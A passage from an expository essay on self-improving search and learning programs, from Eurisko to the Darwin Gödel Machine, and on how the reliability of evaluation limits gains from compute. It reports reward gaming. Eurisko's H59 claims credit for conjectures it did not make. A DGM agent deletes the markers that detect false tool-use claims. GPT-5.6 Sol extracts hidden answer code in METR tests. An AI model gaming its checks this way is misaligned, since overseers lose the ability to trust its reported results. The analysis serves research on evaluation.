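|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet design | 1,300 hours | Simulated battles | Two tournament wins |
| Chip design | About ten times as much | Calculated behaviour, with advice from an expert | Some new devices and design rules |
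| Mathematics | 500 hours | Its own ratings, which people later reviewed | 200 interesting concepts, including 11 heuristics |

Eurisko did best where a simulator could test its designs, but the tasks differed in other ways too, so the simulator may not be the only reason. Lenat thought Eurisko found less in mathematics because great mathematicians had explored the elementary parts for centuries, whereas hardly anyone had explored the rules of the game. He also suspected that he had organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

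### Judging a new heuristic

In fleet design, Eurisko could also test some of its heuristics properly. A rule such as "use more armour" implies a prediction about battles, so Eurisko could use the simulator to test both the rule and the fleet. It had no such test for a heuristic about how to find better concepts or better heuristics. It had to use the heuristic for a while and see whether the results were good.

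Lenat estimated that testing a rule takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts along the way. If each test is a battle lasting 2 to 30 minutes, a dozen tests would take between 24 minutes and six hours.

A dozen tests also give very weak evidence. Suppose that 20% of new concepts are useful, and that a new heuristic would raise this to 30%. Twelve attempts would produce an average of 2.4 useful concepts without the heuristic and 3.6 with it, so chance would easily hide the improvement. Detecting it by the usual statistical standards would require about 300 concepts with the heuristic and 300 without. At the rate of the mathematics runs, this comparison would take about 300 hours.

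The ratings could also go wrong. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum, but Lenat couldn't see what was so good about it. He eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it got credit for conjectures it had not helped to make. Such faults were hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the program's code and could have altered any safeguard. Lenat finally set aside a small part of the code that the heuristics couldn't alter.

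More compute would not have exposed H59, because a longer run would have produced more conjectures for it to put its name on. Another faulty heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that the program had written. By luck, Eurisko deleted that one among the first, which ended the problem.

Lenat had also written the control loops as units so that Eurisko could improve them, but he wrote that letting it change them "has always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Eurisko did use its description of the loops in other ways, for example to detect when it might be stuck in an endless loop.

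Eurisko had slightly more success with smaller pieces of its own code. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two names refer to the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, for whether two objects have the same contents. Eurisko made EQUAL try EQ first, which made EQUAL faster. This revealed a fault in Xerox's version of Lisp, which the programmers then fixed. Eurisko also replaced EQUAL with EQ elsewhere in its code. A few of these changes were improvements, but most introduced errors. Lenat compared a large program to an unstable structure, in which nearly any random change breaks something.

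### Why AM had worked

The published accounts left other researchers unsure how much AM had done by itself. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) took AM as an example of a wider fault in artificial intelligence. They argued that researchers built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which gave others little to build on. They found AM's techniques obscure despite its impressive results. Lenat agreed with their general point but wished they had chosen someone else's program as their example.

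The discovery of prime numbers is a small example of the problem. Lenat's thesis attributes it to the heuristic about extreme results. Haase, who had partly rebuilt both AM and Eurisko at MIT, attributes it in *Discovery Systems* (1987) to a different heuristic, which detected that some ways of factoring a number have exactly two parts. Both heuristics lead to the primes, but they start from different knowledge.

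Lenat and Brown's paper *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which followed the critique in the same journal issue, traced AM's success to the way it represented concepts. AM stored each mathematical definition as a short piece of Lisp, and Lisp has close ties to mathematics. In an example from Lenat's 1983 paper, the definition of a set of sets requires the object to be a set and every member of it to be a set. If the program replaces "set" with "list" throughout, it gets lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Small changes to short definitions often produce sensible concepts in this way. Lenat admitted that, from this point of view, AM's success looked rather like "a fluke".

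Heuristics didn't have this advantage. Some had conditions or actions more than a page long, and small changes to them almost always produced nonsense. Lenat responded by splitting each heuristic among dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. The same operations for changing and combining code then began to produce valid heuristics. If he was right, changing the representation brought an improvement that years of runs had not. But he published no success rates from before and after the change, so nobody can say how large the effect was.

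Haase proposed a different explanation. He described discovery as a cycle in which a program forms new concepts and then uses them to form more. With AM's 115 starting concepts, one way of combining two concepts gives 115², or 13,225, possible results. A program that can't build on those results will run out of candidates, however fast its computer is. If it can build on all of them, the next round has about 178 million candidates, and the program needs heuristics to choose which ones to try.

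According to Haase, AM's most important step, from lists to numbers, failed this test. AM took that step using a heuristic called CANONIZE. AM had one check for whether two lists were equal and a looser one for whether they had the same length. CANONIZE looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length equal, and found it by replacing every item with the letter T. A list of three items became T, T, T, and Lenat named these standard lists "Numbers".

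CANONIZE worked only that once. It could recognise only a few relations, all based on simple changes to lists such as adding or reordering items. It couldn't do anything similar with the numbers it had produced, such as grouping them by their remainders or pairing them to make fractions, as a mathematician might. AM could not have used CANONIZE to make a second step of that kind, however long it ran.

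This is a specific, checkable reason why more compute would not have helped at that point. But it concerns one heuristic in AM, and Haase found other heuristics in AM and Eurisko that could build on their own results. His program, Cyrano, had a version of CANONIZE meant to avoid the fault, but it hadn't yet advanced far enough to show whether the change worked.

In a message to a mailing list, Dietterich (1987), *Lenat's AM program*, pointed out that Lenat had by then published three explanations of AM's success and failure. The first was the lack of new heuristics, the second was the match between Lisp and mathematics, and the last was the lack of everyday knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave this last explanation when they ruled out processor time as an explanation. Nobody had tested any of the three with a proper experiment.

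Dietterich suggested a fourth explanation, that AM's operations happened to generate a space full of interesting concepts, so a brute-force search of the same space would have found them with only moderately more computation. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had already used brute force with a set of such operations to rediscover addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and other concepts. Shen knew what AM had found, which may have influenced his choice of operations. But if Dietterich was right, AM's heuristics contributed little to its success, which came mainly from generic search.

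### The recovered source code

For four decades, researchers arguing about Eurisko had only Lenat's publications to rely on. He said in later years that he hadn't kept a copy of AM or Eurisko. A Lisp programmer, White_Flame, found both programs and described the discovery in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* in November 2023. A search for the AM file names given in Lenat's thesis led to SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. Lenat's files there, which were behind a password until his death, included AM, Eurisko and material related to Traveller.

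Another programmer, seveno4, soon had Eurisko running "with almost no changes". It runs in Medley, a revived version of the Lisp system that Xerox developed in the 1970s and 1980s. The Medley Interlisp Project's *2024 Medley Interlisp Annual Report* confirms that Eurisko works there. The instructions in seveno4's *EURISKO* take a few minutes to follow, and anyone with an ordinary computer can start the program and leave it running.

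Nobody appears to have published the results of a long run of Eurisko on modern hardware. The instructions explain how to compile, start and stop the program, but neither they nor the Medley report describes any discoveries or compares longer runs with shorter ones. So there is still no direct measurement of how Eurisko's results depend on compute.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

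If a modern computer ran Eurisko 10,000 times faster than the Xerox 1100 did, the 1,300 hours of fleet design would take about eight minutes, and a week would provide nearly 1,300 times the original compute. The experiment could therefore give the same program 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute Lenat used. It would need perhaps 20 runs at each level, because a lucky or unlucky early choice could decide the outcome of any single run. It would also need to proceed without anyone removing bad heuristics during a run.

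Three versions of the program should run with the same budgets and battle simulator: the complete Eurisko, one that keeps its starting heuristics but cannot write or change any, and one that alters fleets at random. The finished fleets should then fight a fixed set of opponents that no version had met during its run, to avoid the problem of fleets that improve only against their own predecessors.

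The new heuristics need a separate test, since Eurisko's own ratings are unreliable, as H59's score of 999 shows. One could copy the heuristics from a finished run into a fresh Eurisko, give it changed rules like those of 1982, and see whether it designs better fleets than a fresh copy without those heuristics.

If Eurisko only lacked compute, the complete version's lead over the other two should grow with the computing budget, and its heuristics should help the fresh copy more after longer runs. If its design was at fault, the complete version should level off early, perhaps while random alteration is still improving. If the main difficulty was judging heuristics, the fleets should keep improving because the simulator evaluates them, but the complete version should do no better than the one that can't write heuristics.

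The experiment faces some practical obstacles. The archived files come from Lenat's Stanford account, but the fleet runs were done on Xerox machines, so the surviving version may not be the one that won the tournaments. Parts of the Traveller simulator may also have to be rebuilt. Without Lenat to review the run, a heuristic like H59 could make it fail in its first hour. If that happens, the experiment should be repeated with a fixed rule for removing heuristics that don't help. The program might also empty its agenda long before it used up the larger budgets, which would itself show that it could not use the extra compute.

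## Other programs that control or rewrite themselves

Lenat did not publish a comparison of the time Eurisko's heuristics saved and the time they took to run. Other researchers made this comparison for programs that learned rules to control their own search, and found that such a program could get slower as it learned, even when every rule was correct.

### The utility problem

Steven Minton studied the problem in PRODIGY, a planner that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, such as stacking blocks in a given order. At each step PRODIGY chooses where in the search to continue, which goal to pursue, which action to use and which objects to apply it to. After solving a problem, it picks out choices that failed or worked well, derives the reason from its description of the domain and turns that reason into a control rule. A rule might, for example, reject picking up a block that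 is already in its final place.

A control rule takes time to check at every decision, whether or not it turns out to apply. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, required a rule's total benefits to outweigh the total cost of these checks. Minton called the difference the rule's utility:

utility = average saving × frequency of use − matching cost

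Suppose a rule takes 5 milliseconds to match at each decision, applies 2% of the time and saves 100 milliseconds when it applies. Its utility is 100 × 0.02 − 5 = −3, so it slows each decision by 3 milliseconds on average. On a machine ten times as fast, the saving is 10 milliseconds and the matching time is 0.5, so the rule still adds 0.3 milliseconds per decision. The whole program runs faster on the new machine, but it would run faster still without the rule.

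A faster machine can change the result if people use it for harder problems. If avoiding a bad choice saves 400 milliseconds of search instead of 100, and the other figures stay the same, the rule gains 3 milliseconds. This depends on the savings growing faster than the time spent matching.

PRODIGY kept running totals of the time each rule used and saved, and discarded rules that used more than they saved. According to Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book on the project, only about 20% of the rules survived. With those rules, PRODIGY solved problems two to three times as fast in three small domains, nearly as fast as with rules written by hand. Zito-Wolf found no clear sign that the speed-up grew exponentially with the size of the problem, which it should have done because a good control rule reduces the branching factor.

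Minton's way of judging rules was also unreliable. PRODIGY estimated a rule's savings from a single example and ignored interactions between rules, so two rules that removed the same bad choice could both get credit for it. Gratch and DeJong (1992) replaced this with a statistical test in *COMPOSER*. Their program measured what each new rule would have saved, without letting the rule affect the search, and adopted the rule only when the test reached 90% confidence.

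They tested both methods in three domains. In one, the planner took 346 seconds to solve 100 problems without learned rules, and more than 6,000 seconds with the rules PRODIGY had kept. COMPOSER adopted no rules there, so the planner was no slower than before. In the other two domains, COMPOSER found useful rules and produced faster planners than any rival method.

Careful testing takes more computing. COMPOSER has to match every candidate rule during training without benefiting from it. Gratch and DeJong also tried a stricter test, which accepted no rules within 100 training problems. They ended its trials at the first accepted rule or after 10,000 problems, whichever came first. More compute can therefore help such a program by allowing better tests of its rules, though it can't improve the rules themselves.

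Learning from experience may not have been necessary for some of the gains. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Oren Etzioni argued that PRODIGY did well when it could explain its choices without recursion. A recursive explanation refers to another case of the same kind. For example, one block is stuck because of the block above it, which is stuck because of the block above that. A rule learned from a tower of three blocks may then not apply to a tower of four. Etzioni's own program, STATIC, wrote rules by analysing the description of a domain before solving any problems, and in some cases it matched PRODIGY. But Gratch and DeJong found that keeping every non-recursive rule also made the planner far slower in the domain where PRODIGY failed.

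### Expensive chunks and 100,000 rules in Soar

Soar, a general problem-solving program, learns by chunking. When it can't decide what to do, it sets up a subproblem, solves it, and stores a new rule, or chunk, that gives the answer directly in similar situations. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom showed in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (1990) that chunks could reduce the number of steps Soar took while greatly increasing its running time.

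When Soar searches for a path between two points on a grid, good control rules can lead it almost straight to the destination. But the chunk it learns may include only the fact that a ten-step path connects the points, without the control rules that made the search short. To match the chunk, Soar may have to try every path of that length, which is up to 4^10, or about a million, when each point has four neighbours. Rosenbloom warned that chunking could in this way turn a manageable search into an exponential matching problem.

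Tambe and his colleagues dealt with this by restricting the language in which Soar described the world. If a point has exactly one northern neighbour, one southern neighbour and so on, instead of a set of four neighbours, a chunk that names the directions has only one path to check. However, Soar then needs a separate chunk for each route. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* describes another method, which kept the original control advice as part of the learned rule. This was meant to ensure that the rule never took more computation than the problem-solving it replaced.

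Even rules that each take little computation slow a program down when there are many of them. Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, studied several Soar programs that each learned at least 100,000 rules. One learned 113,938, which *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* describes as the most any AI system had learned. When the programs used Rete, one of the best matching algorithms available, the computation needed for matching rose in proportion to the number of rules.

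Rete saves time by storing partial matches. For a rule with the conditions "the light is red" and "a car is moving", it keeps a list of the facts that satisfy each condition and combines the lists when either changes. Suppose 10,000 rules have "a car is moving" as their second condition, but most of their first conditions are false. Every time a car starts to move, Rete tries to combine this fact with 10,000 lists, most of which are empty.

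Doorenbos's version, Rete/UL, disconnects a rule from the list for its second condition while the list for its first is empty, and reconnects it when the first list gains an entry. It can also do the reverse, but it must never disconnect both sides at once, because then no new fact could activate the rule. *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* describes a way to combine the two kinds of disconnection that provably minimizes interference between them.

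With Rete/UL, learning slowed the test programs much less or not at all. If the matcher takes 1 millisecond instead of 5, the rule in the earlier example saves 1 millisecond overall instead of losing 3. Doorenbos thought this was better than relying on programs to forget most of what they learned, since forgetting would stop them from building up a large body of knowledge. A person wrote the improved algorithm, and Soar's learning method stayed the same. Rete/UL removed an obstacle to learning more rules, but a program that can run with 100,000 rules without slowing down much doesn't necessarily solve harder problems.

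### Choosing which positions to search

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a control layer with a stronger theoretical basis. At each step of its search, their Othello program decided whether continuing was likely to improve its choice of move enough to justify the time.

Suppose a program estimates that its best move so far has a 50% chance of winning and another move has 45%. A further search step has a 10% chance of raising the second estimate to 60%, and otherwise leaves it below 50%. The step is worth 0.1 × (60 − 50), or one percentage point. If the time it takes is worth 0.3 of a point, the program should search. If the time is worth two points and no other step offers more, it should stop and play the best move so far.

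This calculation treats each search step as if it were the last. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) conceded that the assumption is "untenable in general", because a step with no value by itself may be needed for a later discovery. Their program still beat an alpha-beta program with the same evaluation function while searching far fewer positions.

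An improved version considered replies one at a time instead of all at once. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, dated 2013 online but from around 1990) gives the results of two short matches against alpha-beta.

| Alpha-beta depth | Games won by Russell's program | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions searched by Russell's program | Positions searched by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
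| 2 plies | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 plies | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

The program needed about a fifth as many positions as the shallow search and about a sixtieth as many as the deep one. A layer that reduces the branching factor would be expected to give an advantage that grows with depth. If two programs were equally strong, a given side would still score 6–2 or better about one time in seven, so the match doesn't show that Russell's program was stronger. But the results suggest that it could play about as well with much less search.

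The table shows the number of positions searched, not the time taken. Choosing which position to search next took extra calculation, and if this made each position take 60 times as long, the method would save no time. Russell called the results preliminary and expected the method to do even better in Go.

In practice, alpha-beta stayed dominant in Othello, and Logistello used it to play far better than any human. Go programs later adopted a much simpler rule for directing their search, the UCT formula. It also selects which calculation to do next, but it takes almost no computation because it needs only the number of visits and wins for each move. A successful generic search program may therefore contain a small, fixed piece of reasoning about search, so the two approaches are not completely separate.

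### Planning a proof before searching for it

From the late 1980s, Alan Bundy and his group at Edinburgh applied the idea of a control layer to mathematical proof. A proof planner searches among methods, which describe common patterns of proof. Each method specifies when it applies and what it should achieve. The planner links methods into a plan, and an ordinary prover carries out and checks the detailed steps.

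Their best-known method, rippling, is for proofs by induction. Suppose the planner has to show that x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z for all whole numbers. Write s(x) for the number after x. The program may assume the equation for x and must prove it for s(x):

s(x) + (y + z) = (s(x) + y) + z

The prover also has the rule s(a) + b = s(a + b). Rippling uses this rule only to move the extra s outwards. The left side becomes s(x + (y + z)), and the right side becomes s(x + y) + z and then s((x + y) + z). The expressions inside s are now the two sides of the assumed equation, x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z, so the proof is finished. A prover without this guidance might apply the rule in either direction wherever it fits, and could spend a long time on steps that don't lead to a proof.

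Bundy published a critique of his own approach in 2002. He still held that it dramatically reduces search but makes it incomplete, since a planner can miss a proof if none of its methods fits. A faster computer can't help after the planner has tried all of its plans. Someone then has to write another method, as with Wilkins's chess program PARADISE, or hand the problem to a more general prover that can keep searching.

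### What OOPS ran and what the Gödel machine proved

Jürgen Schmidhuber designed two self-improving systems with much stronger mathematical guarantees. One, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), searches for programs that solve a series of tasks and reuses its earlier solutions. It gives each candidate program running time in proportion to the program's probability, so it tries short programs made of likely instructions before long, unlikely ones.

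Suppose a language has 50 equally likely instructions and a task needs a five-instruction program that runs for 100 steps. That program has a probability of 1 in 312.5 million, so the search takes around 31 billion steps. If OOPS has learned from earlier tasks to give each of the five instructions a probability of one tenth, the search takes around 10 million steps. Without such learning, ten times the compute lets it find programs only 0.6 of an instruction longer (log 10 / log 50).

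OOPS also lets a candidate program change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it. In Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, the first task was to print n ones followed by n twos. OOPS found a program for n = 1 within 480,000 steps, which took less than a second, and extended it to n = 2 after about 10 million steps. It eventually found a program that worked for every n. One of that program's instructions raised the probabilities of instructions in existing code, which later made a harder task easier to solve.

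That task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. OOPS found a general solution and ran it on puzzles with up to 30 discs. The largest requires more than a billion moves, so it took 33 billion steps, about 5% of the total time. Earlier learning had therefore helped a program search more efficiently, which Eurisko rarely managed in mathematics. But the experiment covered only two kinds of task. Schmidhuber chose their order and the starting instructions, and the basic search procedure stayed fixed.

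The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, could in principle rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts with a formal description of its code, its hardware, its surroundings and its goal. While one part of the program works on ordinary tasks, another searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite would achieve the goal better than continuing the search. When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the change.

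Schmidhuber proved that any change the machine makes in this way is optimal if the formal description is correct. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will find a useful change within any practical time. The proof must cover the consequences of new code in an uncertain world, which is far harder than checking a SAT proof, and some good rewrites may have no proof. Nobody has run a full Gödel machine on a substantial task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible implementation wasn't possible until agents based on powerful language models arrived, and these agents don't require the proof.

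### Programs that evolve their own reproduction

Ordinary genetic programming keeps crossover and mutation fixed. In autoconstructive evolution, which Lee Spector began developing around 2001, each program in the population also contains the code that produces its offspring. Evolution should gradually favour the ways of making offspring that work better.

In this arrangement, a program that copies itself exactly keeps its current score, while one that makes altered copies usually produces something worse. Exact copies can therefore take over before anything improves. A program's score also doesn't directly measure how well it reproduces, which becomes clear only over later generations.

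In 2016, Spector and his colleagues acknowledged that earlier autoconstructive systems had not solved hard problems, and presented a version that could solve at least some of them. The new version rejected parents whose offspring were too uniform and selected parents in a way that kept the population varied. Their example was an introductory programming exercise in which the program must replace each space in a text with a line break and count the remaining characters.

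Ordinary genetic programming could also solve this exercise. The group compared single successful runs of the two approaches and called the evidence anecdotal. The runs suggested that the methods of reproduction evolved, but not that this produced solutions faster or more reliably. Showing that would require many runs of both systems with equal compute. People also wrote the rules that kept the population varied, and those rules were fixed. Without them, the programs might well have gone back to copying themselves.

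### Automatic tuning and choice of solvers

Programs that configure SAT solvers are much better evidence that a layer above the search can work. A solver may have dozens of settings, such as how often it restarts and how many clauses it deletes. ParamILS, from a group at the University of British Columbia, changes one setting at a time and keeps the change if the solver gets faster on a set of training problems. When no single change helps, it makes several random changes and then goes back to changing one setting at a time.

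The group used it on Spear, a solver that its programmer had already tuned extensively by hand. With the automatic settings, Spear ran on average 4.5 times as fast as with the hand-tuned ones when checking hardware designs, and 500 times as fast when checking software. The speedup depended heavily on the kind of problem, and settings that suit one collection may be poor for another.

SATzilla, from the same university, chooses among whole solvers. It measures features of a new problem, such as the ratio of clauses to variables, predicts how long each solver would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. SATzilla won three gold medals at the 2007 SAT competition. Strategy schedules in theorem provers use a related idea, but SATzilla fits its choice to the individual problem.

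ParamILS and SATzilla are exceptions to the claim that more compute doesn't help hand-built layers that reason about methods. Their designers can use extra compute to run more trials. Testing 1,000 settings on 100 problems at an average of 5 seconds each takes nearly six days on one core, but about 14 hours on ten. However, neither program can invent a technique. ParamILS searches only the settings that programmers made adjustable, and SATzilla can do no better on a problem than the best solver in its collection.

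### Language models that rewrite SAT solvers

SATLUTION goes beyond settings and changes the solver's code. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes how it starts from solvers that entered the 2024 SAT competition and repeats a cycle:

1. A language model studies the code, earlier changes, test results and failures, and plans the next change.
2. It edits the solver, which may involve many files.
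3. The system checks that the new solver gives correct answers and measures its speed on the 2024 competition problems.

The score is the average running time, with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit. If the limit is 5,000 seconds and a solver solves one problem in 100 seconds and fails on another, its score is (100 + 10,000) / 2, or 5,050. A solver can lower its score by solving more problems or by solving them faster.

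According to the same paper, the best evolved solvers beat the human-written winners of the 2025 competition on that year's problems. This is stronger evidence than the improvement on the 2024 problems, because those problems guided the changes. But the solvers started with decades of human work in their code, and the comparison doesn't show how much ParamILS could have gained by tuning the same starting code with the same compute.

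People also wrote SATLUTION's constraints and its initial rules, which contained some basic knowledge about SAT. SATLUTION can revise its rules for making changes as it runs, so part of it is self-modifying. The language model and the requirement that answers be correct stay fixed. AlphaEvolve similarly keeps its evaluator outside the code it changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

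The modern system most like Eurisko is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). It improves a coding agent, which is a language model plus a program that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. The agent edits its own program, which may make it better at making further edits. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses tests on programming tasks instead of the proof Schmidhuber required.

DGM keeps an archive of earlier agents. In each round it picks some of them as parents, with better odds for agents that score well and have had few offspring. Each parent examines its failures and changes its own code, and DGM adds the new agent to the archive if it still works. A version with a mediocre score can therefore lead to a better one several changes later. The agents' improvements included more precise editing tools and the ability to make several attempts and choose among them.

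DGM's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. DGM also did better than two other versions, one whose agents couldn't change the agent making the edits and one that kept no archive. The first comparison, a kind of experiment that Eurisko never had, suggests that self-modification contributed to the result.

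A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, mostly for calls to language models. The two controls don't show what the original agent could have achieved by spending the same money on more attempts at each task. Results from a single budget also can't show whether the gains would continue over a longer run.

DGM leaves the language model unchanged, and the agents can't alter how it maintains the archive and selects parents. The tasks also come from outside the system. Even so, one experiment produced a fault much like Eurisko's H59. The researchers used DGM to try to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false claims.

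*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes this design by judging a version by the performance of its whole line of descendants. Suppose agent A scores 40% but its descendants average 35%, while agent B scores 30% and its descendants average 45%. The system would favour B as a source of further agents. This addresses a problem also found in autoconstructive evolution, where a program that solves problems well may produce poor offspring.

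Live-SWE-Agent makes new tools for itself while working on a task, so it doesn't need a separate period of evolution. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share experience, which lets an improvement in one branch reach the others. In DGM, an agent inherits changes only from its own ancestors, so two branches may each have to discover the same thing.

Hyperagents, a 2026 system, comes closest to Lenat's original aim. It lets agents edit the procedure that produces the edits, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that this approach has brought gains in more than one domain. Eurisko introduced bugs whenever it tried to alter its own control loops. A language model knows far more about programming than Eurisko did, and a system that keeps an archive can return to an earlier version when an edit fails.

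## Cheap and reliable evaluation as the common factor

An archive of earlier versions is useful only if the system can detect which edits failed. Eurisko could test a fleet by simulating a battle, but it had no comparable test for most of its heuristics. This suggests the hypothesis that, for all the methods discussed so far, more compute helps when a program can evaluate its candidates accurately and with little computation, and when its scores are fine enough to show partial progress.

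| Method | What it judges | Cost of one judgement | How the judgement errs | Gain from more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta search in chess | A position | About 8 nanoseconds for Deep Blue's 480 chips together | Misses threats beyond the search depth | 84 to 95 Elo points per doubling for Belle, 14 to 35 for Stockfish 8 at full speed |
| Monte Carlo tree search in Go | A position | One quick game to the end | Systematically misjudges some fights | 392 Elo points for MoGo's first doubling on the full board, 60 for the last |
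| Clause-learning SAT solvers | A solution or a proof | One pass through the clauses or the proof | Never, if the checker is correct | 23 to 118 more problems out of 200 on a machine 20 years newer, leaving out Grasp |
| Saturation provers | A waiting clause | A quick look at its weight and age | Says little about whether a proof needs the clause | Apparently small for one long run, larger for many short ones |
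| Genetic programming | A program or design | Anything from a few sums to a full simulation | Tests can miss cases | Eight times as many results a year with 1,500 times the speed, though the methods changed too |
| Automatic configuration of solvers | A group of settings | Timed runs on training problems | Settings may not suit other problems | Solvers 4.5 to 500 times as fast, but no measurements at different budgets |
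| Eurisko's fleet design | A fleet | 2 to 30 minutes | Can favour fleets that beat only recent rivals | Not measured |
| Eurisko's heuristics | A rule | About a dozen trial concepts | Chance hides real gains, and rules can claim false credit | Not measured |

A 30-minute battle took more than 200 billion times as long as one of Deep Blue's evaluations. The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the hypothesis matters most for Eurisko, and nobody has measured the returns from giving it more computing power.

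### Choosing the best of N candidates

A simple model shows how accuracy trades off against the number of candidates. Suppose a program generates N candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality and score both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is r. A candidate's expected quality is then r times its score, so the expected quality of the winner is

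r · m(N)

where m(N) is the expected value of the highest of N draws from the bell curve.

| Candidates | m(N) | Quality if r = 0.3 | Quality if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 4.38 |

Evaluating five candidates with the accurate score gives a slightly better result than evaluating 1,000 with the poor one, so the accurate score is worth using even if it takes 200 times as much computation per candidate.

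A program can also use compute to make its scores more accurate, by judging each candidate several times and averaging the results, provided the errors are independent. With a budget of 1,000 judgements at r = 0.3, judging 50 candidates 20 times each raises r to about 0.81 and the expected quality to 1.83, nearly twice what the program gets from judging 1,000 candidates once each. COMPOSER similarly tested each control rule on many problems. Averaging doesn't help if the error is the same every time, as it is when random playouts misjudge a capturing race.

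The model leaves out the benefit of partial progress because it draws each candidate separately instead of building on earlier ones. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion combinations, and someone who can tell only whether it opens may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 100 trials are enough.

The model also assumes that the score is as reliable for the top-scoring candidate as for an ordinary one. In practice, the evaluation may badly overrate that candidate.

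### Scores that search can exploit

In early chess programs, this problem appeared as the horizon effect. UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe a program that is about to lose a knight. It sacrifices a pawn, which delays the capture until just beyond the depth it can search, so the knight appears safe. On the next move it sacrifices another pawn for the same reason. It eventually gives up more than the knight was worth and still loses the knight.

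In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar effect in language models. Developers often select a model's outputs with a reward model, a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Because human opinions are expensive to collect, the researchers used one large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then used a small model to pick the best of up to 60,000 outputs. As the small model's score for the chosen output increased, true quality rose at first and later fell. It would have kept rising if the small model's errors had followed a bell curve.

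For the best of n outputs, they found that the gain in true quality closely followed

d · (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

and α and β depend on the reward model. They chose this formula from results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The gain peaks when d = α/2β. If that happens at 1,000 outputs, choosing from 60,000 gives a gain about 9% smaller, for 60 times the work. Larger reward models and more training data generally led to better results.

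A correlation measured on ordinary candidates may not reveal this danger. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), two outputs each occur 49% of the time, and the score ranks them correctly. A third occurs 2% of the time and is poor, but has the highest score. A program that picks the best-scoring of ten random outputs has an 18% chance of choosing the poor one, and with 100 outputs the chance is 87%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates how the average true quality of the chosen output changes with the number sampled, in a case with five possible outputs. It rises from 0.31 for a single random output to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the number grows. With a different flawed score, it falls from the start.

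Pass-or-fail tests have a related limit, because wrong programs sometimes pass them. Suppose a language model writes a correct program 20% of the time and a wrong program that still passes the tests 5% of the time. If it keeps trying until a program passes, that program will be correct 80% of the time (20 out of 25), however many attempts it is allowed. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, checked programs that had passed a standard set of tests against a much larger set. Weaker models produced more false passes, so in many cases no number of attempts by a weaker model could match a single attempt by a strong one.

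When Stroebl and colleagues also counted a penalty for each false pass, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Problems that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and a pass on a hard problem is more likely to be false. Proof checkers don't have this weakness because they never accept a wrong proof.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that such flaws can affect a measurement. It wanted to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies as cheating. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other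 public model it had tested with the same setup.

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The report compares scoring methods, not amounts of compute, so it doesn't show that a longer search would lead to more cheating. But the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, so a program that improves on such a test could be getting better at programming or at cheating. The same doubt applied to Eurisko's H59 on a much smaller scale.

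### When deeper search makes decisions worse

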